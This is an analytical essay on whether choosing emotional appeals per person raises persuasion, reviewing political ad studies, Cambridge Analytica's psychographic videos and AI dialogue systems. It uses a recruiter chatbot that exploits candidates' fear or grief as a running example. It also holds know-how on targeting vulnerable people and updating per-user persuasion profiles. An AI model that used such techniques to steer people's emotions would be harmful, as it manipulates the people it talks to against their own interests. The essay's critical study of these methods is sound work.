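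Democrats responded more to advertisements that favoured their own side (0.11 points) than to those that favoured Republicans (−0.03). A campaign can't use that difference to choose its messages, because a Republican campaign won't send Democrats advertisements that favour the Democratic candidate. Selection gain depends on differences between messages that all serve the same persuader.

Coppock and colleagues conclude that campaigns should think carefully before paying to target or tailor advertisements. They were judging absolute size, so their conclusion is compatible with the 70% advantage. They estimated each advertisement's effect on opinions of candidates separately by voters' party and by whether voters lived in a closely contested state. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.15 points, which is tiny on a five-point scale but three times the average effect. If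 all of that variation were useful for choosing, a campaign with four advertisements and predictions that correlated at 0.3 with the true effects would gain about 0.05 points, doubling the effect of an average advertisement. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the variation comes from differences between advertisements that apply to everyone, or from voters preferring their own side. Personalization could nearly double a persuasive effect and still leave it too small for anyone to notice in a single conversation.

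The statistical tests also do not rule out some differences between groups. The researchers could reject identical effects across groups for opinions of the candidates (p = 0.0002), but not for voting intentions. The paper gives the p-value for voting intentions as 0.96, which makes the effects look almost perfectly uniform, but later errata correct it to 0.0961. The study did not measure personality, moral values or need for cognition.

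*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The average effect on voting intentions ranged from 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 presidential race to 2.3 points in the 2018 races. The advertisements' true effects had a standard deviation of about half the average, so one advertisement was commonly 50% better or worse than another.

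These advertisements differ in their effect on the whole audience, so the differences affect the second term of the formula and show how much a persuader can gain by finding the best single appeal. With a spread of that size, the best of four advertisements would be about 50% more effective than their average, and the campaign could choose it without knowing anything about individual voters.

Testing is also hard to replace with theory. Research assistants rated the advertisements for features such as tone and whether they tried to evoke anger or enthusiasm. Hewitt and colleagues found that almost none of these features consistently predicted success across elections, so a campaign that always appealed to enthusiasm, or always to anger, would have had no reliable advantage. Intuition may be no better, because, as Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, we're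 bad at discounting our own reaction to an advertisement when we predict how it will affect people unlike us.

The results were broadly similar for men and women and for supporters of different parties, and effects varied slightly between advertisements within every subgroup. Choosing per person could still help if the best advertisement for women was different from the best one for men. To estimate the gain, researchers would have to check whether the same advertisements worked best in each group.

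### Differences between individuals

Group averages can also hide differences between people within a group. If half of all Democrats respond best to fear and half to hope, the two appeals may have the same average effect on Democrats, and a campaign that knows only their party can't choose between them. Researchers who show each person only one message can't easily detect these differences, because they never see how the same person would have responded to the other message.

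Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, avoided the problem by exposing each person to several influence strategies repeatedly. In their first experiment, 179 students rated science fiction novels accompanied by recommendations that appealed to popularity ("Over a million copies sold!"), authority or scarcity. Appeals to popularity raised ratings on average, but their estimated effect was negative for 41% of the students. Many of those estimates could be due to chance, since each student saw only two books with that kind of recommendation. Even so, the negative effect was statistically significant for 13% of them. Some students responded badly to appeals to authority but well to appeals to popularity, and this kind of difference makes it worthwhile to choose appeals per person.

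The second experiment followed 70 students over three sessions about a week apart and found stable differences between them, so passing moods can't explain most of the variation. Questionnaires about personality and need for cognition explained only a small part of it. In the formula, s was large compared with the average effects, but r would have been low for a persuader who relied on questionnaires.

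This could explain why Tappin and colleagues gained nothing from using extra traits. People may differ a lot in what persuades them, but in ways that standard profiles don't measure. Kaptein and Eckles therefore recommend directly modelling how people responded to earlier attempts to influence them. An online shop can do this easily because it sees what each customer buys, whereas a political campaign rarely finds out how someone voted. A recruiter's chatbot that talked to Ben for several weeks could appeal to pride one day and fear the next, and record how he responded.

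It isn't clear how far the finding extends to emotional appeals. A claim that a book is a bestseller gives readers a reason to expect it to be good, while an appeal to pride or fear changes how they feel about facts they may already know. Rating a novel also matters much less to most people than moving abroad. Researchers could adapt the design by showing each participant several decisions, stressing different emotions that fit them, and testing whether earlier responses predict later ones.

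### When a small gain might matter

If choosing the emotion adds half a point to an average person's willingness to take a job, the effect on any one candidate is negligible, but it may matter to a persuader who reaches millions of people. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* makes this argument about political messages matched to personality. Its simulation suggests that closely matched messages would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 than messages with a typical degree of mismatch, and some elections are decided by smaller margins.

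The simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate a message above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. But someone can find a message persuasive without changing their vote, and someone whose rating rises slightly past the midpoint hasn't necessarily changed their mind. The simulation also uses mismatched messages as its baseline, so the figure of 2,490 people doesn't measure how much choosing per person adds to the best single appeal.

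Any argument from scale holds only if effects measured in a survey carry over to real decisions, last until people make them, and aren't canceled out by the other side's personalized messages. In an election both sides can personalize, but nobody is sending Ana equally well-chosen reasons to stay at home. The argument also requires that the persuader can't get the same benefit more cheaply. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a $5 million campaign and found that testing its advertisements and showing everyone the best one would win about 15,000 extra votes. Personalization would have to do better than that, and *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for accurately targeted messages over the best untargeted one.

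A small average gain can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose one appeal raises willingness by 20 points in 5% of candidates, because they are grieving or deeply in debt, and lowers it by 2 points in everyone else. Sending it to everybody would lower average willingness by 0.9 points, so no sensible recruiter would do that. If the best single appeal raises everyone's willingness by 4 points, a recruiter who could identify the 5% and send them the other appeal instead would raise the overall average by only another 0.8 points, but those people's willingness would rise by an extra 16. Personalization would therefore make it worthwhile to use an appeal that would backfire in a mass mailing.

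This argument assumes that such people exist and that the persuader can find them. Finding them is difficult when they are rare. If 50 of 1,000 candidates were vulnerable, a system with 90% accuracy would flag 45 of them, but it would also flag 95 of the others. The gain would drop from 0.8 points to 0.15, and an experiment would need an enormous sample to detect it. Yet nine in ten of the vulnerable people would still receive the appeal that moves them by 20 points. To test for this, researchers would have to decide in advance which people might be vulnerable, recruit enough of them, and report the effects on them separately.

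## What did psychographic advertising achieve before language models?

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, offered campaigns something close to personalized selection. It scored American voters on the Big Five personality traits and made different advertisements for people with different personalities. According to the magazine Mother Jones, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, called this "our secret sauce". The company is best known for working on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, but the clearest examples of its method come from the 2014 midterm elections, when it worked for a Super PAC run by John Bolton, a Republican foreign policy adviser. A Super PAC is a campaign group that may spend unlimited money on an election but may not coordinate with candidates.

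### Fear for neurotic voters

In North Carolina, Bolton's group supported Thom Tillis, the Republican Senate candidate. In January 2020, after a former employee leaked company documents, the news site Quartz published five videos from this campaign, one for each Big Five trait. Quartz didn't authenticate the documents, but they link to real videos on the group's YouTube channel.

All five videos were about national security. The video for voters high in neuroticism stressed growing dangers abroad and the need for strong, stable leaders. It combined pictures of violent chaos with one of a young boy waving an American flag. The video for voters high in openness presented refugees from Iraq and Syria as people in need of protection. Agreeable voters heard about leaving children a safer world, and extraverted voters heard about courage and leadership. The video for conscientious voters presented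 Tillis as a man with a plan to keep America safe. In a leaked email, *OCEAN LIBRARY VOL1 BOLTON* (2020), an employee explained that conscientious people are orderly and traditional and admire the same qualities in leaders.

The Richmond Observer reported that the videos ran on satellite television, where advertisers could target individual subscribers. MIT Technology Review's *How Political Candidates Know If You're Neurotic* (2016) reported that Tillis's own campaign also sent different pictures to people with different personalities. Agreeable people got a picture of Tillis smiling in front of green foliage, while neurotic people got one of a soldier's face smeared with camouflage paint, with the promise "Your safety is his top priority."

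These advertisements come closer to personalized selection than most of the experiments discussed below. The candidate and the subject of the videos stayed the same, while the emotion changed from fear to compassion or admiration. But the videos also differed in the information they gave. A voter who saw the refugees learned something about the war in Syria that a voter who saw the boy with the flag may not have, so even if a video succeeded, its emotion might not have been the reason.

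Advertisers who send different versions to different voters can also evoke conflicting emotions. King (2022), in *Microtargeted Political Ads*, notes that Tillis's supporters could have shown some voters the sympathetic video about refugees and others a warning that refugees bring extremism. Hardly anyone would have seen both. King knows of no campaign that has done this to a significant extent.

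### The company's own evidence

In the leaked documents, Cambridge Analytica reported that 34% of the neurotic voters who saw the frightening video named national security as their most important issue, compared with 22% of a general control group. This comparison can't separate the effect of the video from the effect of being neurotic, because neurotic people may worry more about terrorism and war even if they haven't seen the video. If 30% of neurotic voters would have named national security anyway, the video raised the share by 4 points rather than 12.

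A fair test needed a control group of neurotic voters who didn't see the frightening video. The company also had to show neurotic voters the other four videos, and everyone else the frightening one, to rule out that the frightening video worked best on all voters.

The documents gave a similar result for conscientious voters and none for the other three groups. Voters can also name national security as an important issue without voting for Tillis. Channel 4's *New documents reveal Cambridge Analytica pitched unique social media data* covered another pitch, in which the company claimed to have raised turnout among target voters by an average of 8% for an advocacy group. That figure also comes from the company's own sales pitch, and a campaign can influence turnout without tailoring emotional appeals to individual voters.

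In 2016, MIT Technology Review reported that no published data showed that the company's approach added any real value. Daniel Kreiss, a professor of political communication, told the magazine that basic facts such as party registration, age and voting history already predict how people vote, and that other data add only a marginal advantage. But a campaign choosing between fear and hope needs to know what would change someone's mind, not just how they are likely to vote. Tappin and colleagues later found a similar result for persuasion, with no further gain from adding traits to a single characteristic such as party.

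### What the regulator found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, investigated Cambridge Analytica and its parent company, SCL. By the time it reported to Parliament, the ICO had reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents (ICO, 2020).

Some of the company's personality scores came from an app by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 Facebook users took its personality quiz and let it collect their data, including the pages they had "liked". The app could also collect data about their friends, which by Facebook's estimate brought the total to as many as 87 million people. Kogan modelled how likes correlated with personality and used the model to predict the traits of people who hadn't taken the quiz. His company then passed data or predictions on about 30 million American voters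 to SCL. According to Quartz, it isn't clear whether the work for Bolton used any of this material.

The ICO found that SCL mostly used free, widely available software to build its models, trying different methods and keeping whichever predicted best. Ordinary software might predict personality well, but the ICO thought that these models, which had some success with people whose data had gone into building them, were probably much less accurate for anyone else. A model can pick up coincidences in its data that don't recur in new people. A campaign that relies on such scores will often send fear appeals to the wrong voters, and could do worse than one that uses the best single appeal for everyone.

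In internal messages, SCL's staff also expressed some scepticism about the accuracy of the predictions and concern about how the company's public statements compared with what it was really doing. The company advertised over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. In September 2015, its datasets included psychographic inventories with 10 data points each on 30 million people.

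The ICO was investigating the use of personal data and didn't measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. It also couldn't determine whether any specific campaign had used Kogan's data, or which parts of it. Its findings give good reason to distrust the company's claims about predicting personality, but they don't rule out that a frightening video influenced some of the people who saw it. Any such effect was probably small, judging by the campaign advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested.

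In Scientific American's *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, the psychologist Sander van der Linden argues that academic studies may underestimate psychographic advertising, because they test one or two messages at a time while predictive analytics companies test tens of thousands a day on many audiences. However, that much testing could also find a more effective single appeal to use on everyone, which would raise the standard that personalized selection has to beat.

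### Matching product advertisements to personality

Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) wrote five advertisements for the same mobile phone, one for each Big Five trait, before Cambridge Analytica began its work for Bolton. Each advertisement appealed to what people with that trait tend to care about, such as social attention for extraverts or threats and uncertainty for neurotic people. *Inside the Voter's Mind* (Krotzek, 2019) cites their finding that people evaluated an advertisement more favourably when it matched their personality, and adapts their approach to politics. However, a favourable evaluation is easier to obtain than a sale. Mentioning threats may well make readers afraid, but it also changes the reasons they are given for buying the phone.

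*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with Facebook advertisements that reached over 3.5 million people. The researchers matched the advertisements to people's extraversion or openness, which they inferred from people's likes. Matched advertisements got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

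According to the trade publisher WARC, the researchers judged each person from a single like. One experiment used advertisements for a British beauty retailer, which led to more than 10,000 clicks and 390 purchases. The other two used advertisements for a crossword app and a shooting game. If matched and mismatched advertisements for the retailer reached equal audiences, a 50% advantage would mean about 234 purchases from the matched advertisements and 156 from the mismatched ones. The 78 extra purchases are worth having if matching costs nothing, but they are very few compared with the number of people reached. Lyle Ungar, who studies the psychology of social media, also told Quartz that few people clicked, and added that the study dealt with products, not politics.

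The researchers matched the style of the appeal to people's traits, but didn't assign specific emotions such as pride or fear. The figures of 40% and 50% are the largest effects they found, so they are a poor guide to what an advertiser could usually expect. The comparisons also didn't measure how much better personalized selection works than showing everyone the best single appeal, because a mismatched or unpersonalized advertisement is not necessarily that appeal.

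### Did Facebook's algorithm produce the result?

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that these experiments hadn't randomized who saw which advertisement. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but an algorithm is more likely to show each advertisement to the members it predicts will respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people. Braun and Schwartz (2021) call the extent of this difference divergent delivery.

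Suppose that younger women click on 2% of beauty advertisements and older women on 1%, regardless of what the advertisements look like. If Facebook shows a lively advertisement to an audience of 80% younger and 20% older women, and a quiet one to equal numbers of each, 1.8% of viewers will click on the lively advertisement and 1.5% on the quiet one. The lively one will look 20% more effective, although neither group prefers it.

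In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field experiments, but thought the algorithms were unlikely to explain the original results. They emphasized that an advertisement's effect had depended on the audience's personality in several experiments that used different methods. This is a good argument, because if younger women are simply more likely to click, the lively advertisement should look better among both outgoing and reserved people. To produce what looks like an effect of matching, the algorithm would have to find the people more likely to click for the lively advertisement in one audience and for the quiet advertisement in the other, and something similar would have to happen in the other experiments.

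But the algorithm could also have made a real effect look bigger, because it learns from early responses. If a few outgoing women click on the lively advertisement, Facebook will show it to more people like them, who may like such advertisements more than the average person in the audience does. A slight preference for matched advertisements could then turn into a large difference in clicks. So matching may have had some effect even if the 40% and 50% figures are too high. Clicks and purchases alone can't show how much too high they are.

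Researchers could now run a better test. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) analysed large datasets from Meta, which owns Facebook. They found that Meta's Lift experiments, which measure a campaign's effect by withholding it from a random group, give valid results. They also found that advertisers comparing two versions of an advertisement can reduce divergent delivery enough to make the comparison meaningful. Three of the five authors work for Meta, so independent confirmation would be useful.

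### Matching political advertisements to personality

Krotzek tested matching advertisements to personality, using a fictional candidate for Congress in Oregon. In November 2017 he recruited 199 American adults through social media and gave them a short personality test. Each then had 30 seconds to look at one of five advertisements, chosen at random and designed to look like a sponsored Facebook post. The advertisements differed only in their text. The one for neurotic people focused on threats, uncertainty and social exclusion, while others focused on themes such as cooperation, efficiency or new ideas.

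Krotzek measured the match as a person's score, from 1 to 5, on the trait their advertisement was meant for. Each extra point went with a rating of the candidate that was 3.7 points warmer on a 100-point scale, or about 15 points between the lowest and highest possible match. Most people's match scores were much closer together than that, and a difference of one standard deviation in match went with ratings only about 0.15 standard deviations warmer. The result just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = .044). Matching had no reliable effect on how likely people thought they were to vote for the candidate.

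Even the warmer ratings may not come from matching. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so people shown the advertisement for agreeable people would tend to have higher match scores than people shown the one for neurotic people. If everyone liked the first advertisement better, Krotzek's analysis would show a benefit of matching where there was none. Agreeable people might also rate any candidate warmly. He adjusted for gender, political interest, political orientation and party, but the predictors he lists don't include which advertisement people saw or their scores on all five traits.

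Analysing each advertisement separately avoids the first of these problems, and when Krotzek did so he found no significant effects. With about 40 people per advertisement, though, he could have detected only a fairly strong correlation (about .3 or more), so the threatening advertisement may still work better on neurotic people. He also tested whether matching worked by making people feel better about what they had read, and found no significant evidence that it did. He measured how pleased or displeased they felt, so he would have missed a shift from, say, sadness to fear.

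Zarouali and colleagues report stronger results in *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting* (2022). They used an algorithm to infer how extraverted participants were from text they had written, then showed them a political advertisement that either matched or didn't match that trait. In a second experiment, they repeated the procedure with emotionally charged advertisements to test whether matching could also work through feelings. Advertisements that matched participants' personalities persuaded them more strongly.

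The second experiment is the most relevant of this group to personalized selection because the researchers deliberately used emotion and chose the advertisement based on an inferred trait. A recruiter's chatbot could similarly infer a trait from Ana's messages and use it to choose an emotional appeal. However, the experiment again compared matched with mismatched advertisements, so it doesn't show a selection gain.

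In *Is Personality Key?*, Decker and Krämer (2023) tested whether personality still matters when a campaign also knows people's opinions. They gave 368 people a political statement that either agreed or disagreed with their attitudes, written in either an extraverted or an introverted style. The two styles changed the manner of the message, not its emotion. The advertisement was more effective when it agreed with people's attitudes. The extraverted style had no general benefit, but its effect on how people evaluated the advertisement depended on how extraverted they were.

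People were more willing to vote for the sponsor of a statement that went against their attitudes if its style was introverted. Decker and Krämer suggest that people take a challenge to their views better when it is put calmly. A campaign could use this finding without knowing anyone's personality, as long as it knew who disagreed with its message. Brader's experiments with enthusiasm and fear also suggested choosing appeals based on people's existing preferences.

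### Traits and emotions with repeated support

The evidence for matching advertisements to personality is broadest for extraversion. Matching on this trait helped in Matz and colleagues' Facebook experiments and in the research by Zarouali and colleagues, and Decker and Krämer found that it affected how people evaluated an advertisement. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* later found the effect again with phone advertisements written by a language model. These studies mostly concern how an advertisement addresses outgoing or reserved people, and they don't show that extraverts respond best to any particular emotion.

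Several studies also support matching advertisements to openness. Besides the work by Matz and colleagues, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used political advertisements from Facebook that a language model had classified by how well they suited open people. It followed an earlier finding that matched advertisements seem more persuasive, but some of its participants came from the same pool as that earlier research, so the two results aren't fully independent. Openness is also hard to connect with one emotion, because an open person might react to the video about refugees with compassion, hope, or simply interest.

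The evidence is much weaker for neuroticism, the trait behind Cambridge Analytica's most frightening video. It comes from the company's own comparison with an unsuitable control group, the neuroticism version of the phone advertisement, and Krotzek's null result from 40 people. Fear may not even be the right appeal, since someone who worries easily may respond better to reassurance. The evidence for agreeableness and conscientiousness comes mainly from the phone advertisements, apart from the company's figure for conscientious voters.

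No pairing of a specific emotion with a Big Five trait has support from more than one of these experiments. Only the second experiment by Zarouali and colleagues set out to match emotionally charged advertisements to a trait, and that trait was extraversion.

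## How can an AI system pick the emotion to stress for a given person?

A recruiter's chatbot that could appeal to Ben's pride or his fear has to estimate something about him, choose an appeal, write it, observe his reply and update its estimate before the next message. It can repeat this cycle at every turn of a conversation, whereas Cambridge Analytica scored voters in advance and then sent them finished videos.

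An AI system can also combine assessing the person and choosing an emotion into one step. A language model can respond to a person's last message in a way that suits them without ever producing a personality score or naming an emotion. This makes the choice hard to study, because the system may have no record of it.

### Estimating the person

Krotzek measured personality with a questionnaire, but a chatbot would usually have to infer it from what people type. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) tested how well language models can do this. It used PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. The conversations average 20 turns, and the collection includes participants' Big Five scores, so the researchers could check the models' estimates against them.

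The study compared three ways to infer a person's traits: asking Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta; training linear probes on the same model; and asking GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from OpenAI. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as whether a writer is extraverted, from the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text. No method was best for every trait. The probes did slightly better on extraversion, while asking Llama worked best for conscientiousness.

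Larger models may well do better, and so may models with longer records of a person's messages. GPT-4.1 Nano's errors shrank fairly steadily as the conversation went on, and a company with both a chatbot and an advertising business could draw on months of messages. But the researchers point out that a few polite lines about a charity reveal very little about whether someone is introverted.

The errors were smaller for agreeableness than for extraversion. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that agreeableness may show more clearly in text, but people's agreeableness scores may also have varied less. The study measured error as the average squared gap between the estimated and true scores, which is small whenever people's scores lie close together and the estimates fall near the middle. If nearly everyone scored about 4 out of 5 on agreeableness, a program that always output 4 would have a very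 small error, but it would be useless to the recruiter because it would give Ana and Ben the same score.

The probes' personality estimates also seem to reflect passing reactions. In one conversation, a clarifying question made the estimate of a person's agreeableness drop sharply, and the estimate of their neuroticism fell to the lowest possible score at the turn where they agreed to donate. In another, estimated neuroticism was highest while the person was refusing. Personality doesn't change that fast, so the probes were probably measuring how well the conversation was going. That would explain why low agreeableness and high neuroticism scores in turns 3 to 5 identified many of the people who were not persuaded.

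Such reactions can still help match an appeal to someone's mood, as in the experiments by DeSteno and colleagues, and bodily signals such as heart rate might also reveal moods. But if a long application form made Ben short-tempered one evening and a chatbot therefore recorded him as neurotic, it could keep choosing fear for weeks.

Even an accurate trait score only partly predicts which emotion will work. Suppose a chatbot's estimates from chat correlate at 0.4 with people's real trait scores, and those scores correlate at 0.3 with the effect of each emotion. If the chatbot has no other information about how someone will respond, its predictions correlate with the true effects at only 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In the earlier example with four emotions, that would reduce the selection gain from 0.9 points to less than 0.4.

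A system could estimate what the person thinks about the decision rather than their personality. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes working backwards from what people say to what they intend, then to what they want, and then to what they believe. Its labels record desire as −1 (against the proposal), 0 (hesitant) or 1 (in favour), and beliefs as short statements, such as a worry about risk. A worry stays in the labels until something later in the conversation resolves it.

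The recruiter could use such a list to learn things that a Big Five score doesn't include, such as whether Ben has already said he's anxious about leaving his mother.

Ma and colleagues report that a fairly small model using their method beat GPT-5 by 1.2% at predicting desires, 22.8% at predicting beliefs and 17% at predicting the persuader's strategy. Language models proposed the labels used as correct answers and human annotators checked them, so a high score means agreement with an outsider's interpretation of the dialogue. Eight of the 23 volunteer annotators failed the qualifying test, which required more than 90% accuracy, so even people who had studied the definitions often applied them differently.

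### Telling a language model about the person

The simplest way to choose an appeal is to let a language model do it. The recruiter tells the model that Ben is highly neurotic and asks for a persuasive message. The appeal in that message depends on what the model learned to associate with neurotic people.

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, asked 19 models for arguments to change someone's mind on a controversial question, such as whether the death penalty should be allowed. Each prompt described the person as low, medium or high on one Big Five personality trait. Half of the prompts asked for emotional arguments and half for rational ones. The models completed 9,171 of the 11,400 tasks. The researchers then counted words with LIWC, a program that sorts vocabulary into psychological categories.

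Text for highly neurotic people contained more anxiety words, such as "worry" and "afraid", than text for people low in neuroticism. Across the nine models with a statistically significant difference, the average difference was 0.41 percentage points, or about one extra word in a 250-word message. If the other ten models showed no difference, the average across all 19 would be about 0.2 points. Words for negative emotions in general were also more common, by 0.56 points in six models, although sadness words were rare throughout.

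When told that someone is neurotic, many models move towards the emotion that Cambridge Analytica chose for neurotic voters, but not very far. We also can't tell from word counts whether a message would frighten anyone. "You needn't worry about the move" contains an anxiety word, yet most people would find it reassuring. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues didn't show the messages to readers, so we don't know whether the extra words made the messages more persuasive.

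The models' adjustments also don't follow the evidence about people. Extraversion has the broadest support in experiments on matching advertisements to personality, but the models didn't vary their use of any of the words that the researchers expected them to adjust for extraverts. Two models used fewer words about thinking in text for open people, although the researchers had expected more. The researchers suggest that the models may have a limited understanding of how such words persuade open people. A recruiter who relied on the model's judgment would be using associations that nobody had tested on candidates.

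Those associations can be stereotypes. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write 1,320 short messages about energy and climate for men and women in four age groups. The messages also varied by American region, theme and side of the debate. A classifier then estimated how strongly each message expressed 27 emotions.

In messages about future generations, Llama expressed more caring, admiration, joy and sadness to women than to men, and Mistral expressed more desire, sadness and nervousness to women. In messages about support for climate policy, GPT-4o expressed more approval to men and more optimism, desire and gratitude to women. All three models worded their messages to men more confidently, using more words like "will" and "must" and fewer like "might" and "perhaps".

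The emotion results come from small samples, because the design has only 20 messages per model for each gender and theme. With 27 emotions and a neutral category, between one and two differences would look significant by chance, on average, even if gender had no effect. The greater sadness in messages to women is harder to dismiss as chance, because it appeared in two models on both themes.

If these habits carry over to job offers, a model that knew only Ana's and Ben's genders might dwell on family with her and on the merits of the job with him. That would be a bad choice for both the recruiter and Ana. Her sadness about her parent is the emotion most likely to stop her from accepting, and pride is the one that moves her most. A demographic label can produce messages that look personal but ignore everything that distinguishes Ana from other women her age. Islam measured wording, not its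 effect on readers, so the differences might not have changed anyone's mind.

### Training a system to choose

A developer can replace such associations with trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually learns which actions lead to more reward. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, used this method to train a system that asks for donations to Save the Children.

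The system chooses from 27 strategies, including appealing to the charity's credibility, making a logical argument, praising the user and asking how much they'd like to give. It then looks for a suitable sentence among the things people said in PersuasionForGood. If nothing there is close enough, a language model writes the reply.

The choice depends on 384 numbers that summarize the conversation so far and 81 that estimate the user's personality. The 81 numbers represent 32 attributes recorded in the PersuasionForGood dataset. Twenty-five of these attributes, such as personality scores, are already numerical. The other seven are categories, and the researchers convert each into eight numbers, for a total of 25 + 7 × 8 = 81. A separate model updates all 81 estimates at every turn, using the latest exchange.

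The system then predicts, for each strategy, how much reward it will collect over the rest of the conversation if it uses that strategy next. It splits the prediction into two parts:

predicted reward = value of the situation + advantage of the strategy over the average strategy

The first part is the same for all 27 strategies, so only the second part affects which one the system picks. If the system learns from the 81 numbers only that Ana is generous, it can expect a larger donation from her, but it has no reason to choose a different strategy for her than for Ben.

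The reward combines three results:

reward = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

The last term penalizes the system when users go back on what they agreed to. It's meant to discourage empty promises, and Zeng and colleagues report that including it led to fewer retractions. But changing one's mind is sometimes wise. If Ben agreed to the job in a rush of enthusiasm and then remembered his mother, a recruiter's system with this penalty would count his second thoughts as a failure. After enough such cases, it could learn to avoid subjects that make people reconsider.

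Versions of the system that used the personality estimates generally earned more reward than versions that didn't. No real person donated anything in this comparison, because Mistral 7B, a small language model, played the potential donors in the 1,000 conversations that provided training data and in the 240 that tested each version. The researchers didn't assume that it stayed in a consistent character, so the 81 numbers may have described the latest lines of text more than any stable personality.

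In the paper's sample conversation, the simulated donor calls the appeal a "fantastic opportunity". When asked how much it would like to give, the donor asks the system whether $2 would feel comfortable and explains how many children that would feed. Real people who are asked for money seldom take over the fundraiser's role like this.

The rewards were also predictions, made by three small models that the researchers trained on the human conversations to predict agreement, donations and changes of mind. The donation model explained about 16% of the variation in the human data and the change-of-mind model about 6%. The agreement model explained 1.5%, which wasn't reliably above zero, although agreement had as much weight in the reward as donations. A system that searches for the highest predicted reward will also tend to find strategies whose predicted reward is too high.

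Simulated conversations can also differ from real ones in when people decide. Jaipersaud and colleagues found that people in the real conversations of PersuasionForGood usually decided around the middle. In a collection of dialogues written by a language model, the person being persuaded stayed sceptical almost to the end and decided in the last turn or two. A system trained on the model-written dialogues might save its best appeal until after a real person had said no.

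Zeng and colleagues compared their system with others that could also react to the conversation but lacked the personality estimates. They didn't compare it with the best single sequence of strategies to use with everyone, so even if the simulated donors had behaved like people, the experiment wouldn't have measured the gain from personalized selection.

### Responding to the emotion a person already feels

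Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, describe a negotiating system that attends much more closely to emotion. In one of its two settings, which is close to the job-abroad example, the system plays an employer and the user plays a candidate, and they bargain over salary, working hours and promotion.

Before each reply, PRISMA writes out its reasoning. It labels the user's emotion as one of eleven emotions or neutral, and states what triggered it and how the user interprets the situation. Next, it considers another point of view and a more constructive way of seeing the situation. Finally, it picks one of twelve strategies for handling the emotion, justifies the choice and writes the reply. In the paper's example, a candidate confidently demands a high salary. PRISMA links the demand to a wish for recognition and leadership, chooses positive framing, and makes a counteroffer that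 emphasizes promotion and growth.

This is a form of tailoring by emotion. PRISMA's strategies are meant to strengthen pleasant emotions, calm unpleasant ones or keep the tone neutral. PRISMA would try to calm Ben's fear about the shrinking team, whereas the recruiter in the job-abroad example wants him to feel that fear.

PRISMA personalizes the suppression of emotions, which experiments on emotional messages usually leave out. It chooses which emotion to try to calm based on what the user has just expressed. If Ben were angry because the company had offered him less than his colleagues, PRISMA might answer in soothing language. His anger would fit the situation, but nothing in the twelve strategies requires the system to check whether an emotion is fitting before trying to reduce it. Kajare and colleagues want the system to seek agreements that benefit both sides and to let users see its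 reasoning. A candidate who could read "the user is angry, so calm him down" would at least know what the system was trying to do.

PRISMA learned its strategies from dialogues that ChatGPT wrote after the researchers had composed a few examples by hand. During training, a line of reasoning counted as good if it led to a reply that closely resembled the one in the dialogue. The system therefore learned to imitate ChatGPT's portrayal of an emotionally intelligent employer, not to find out what persuades people. Human raters scored it above the strongest alternative, giving it 4.36 out of 5 for bargaining in the job setting, compared with 4.18. The raters were judging dialogue, and the researchers leave controlled studies with users for later.

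The systems from Zeng's, Kajare's and Ma's teams choose among ways of talking. Praise might make Ana proud and a personal story might make her sad, but none of the systems chooses among pride, hope, fear and sadness as alternatives that all fit the same facts. A developer could easily change the list of options, but it would be harder to establish which emotions fit each person's situation and to obtain rewards from real decisions.

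After choosing an emotion, the system would also need to write a message that evokes it without giving people false grounds for it. In the sample conversation by Zeng and colleagues, the system tells the donor that it's a relief that there are people "like you who still care", when the donor has only said something kind about the charity. Similarly, if the recruiter's chatbot chose pride for Ana and then praised her for achievements it knew nothing about, the pride it evoked would be unfounded, even if pride was the right emotion to choose.

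### Learning from a person's own replies

The chatbot could also start with no theory of Ben's personality and track which appeals work on him, as Kaptein and Eckles recommended. Kaptein and colleagues call the resulting record a persuasion profile. Unlike a psychographic profile, it records how Ben responded to appeals rather than what kind of person he is.

Suppose pride appeals get a favourable reply from 60% of candidates and fear appeals from 50%. The chatbot could start as if it had already tried each emotion ten times on Ben, with six successes for pride and five for fear. If its first pride appeal fails, its estimate for pride becomes 6/11, or 55%, so it tries pride again. After three failures in a row, the estimate is 6/13, or 46%, and fear becomes the better choice.

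The chatbot would switch much sooner if it gave less weight to the averages. If it treated them as two earlier attempts, a single failure would lower the estimate for pride to 1.2/3, or 40%. The right weight depends on how much people differ. If they hardly differ, Ben's three failures are probably bad luck and the chatbot should keep using pride. If they differ a lot, the failures are better evidence about Ben than the averages are.

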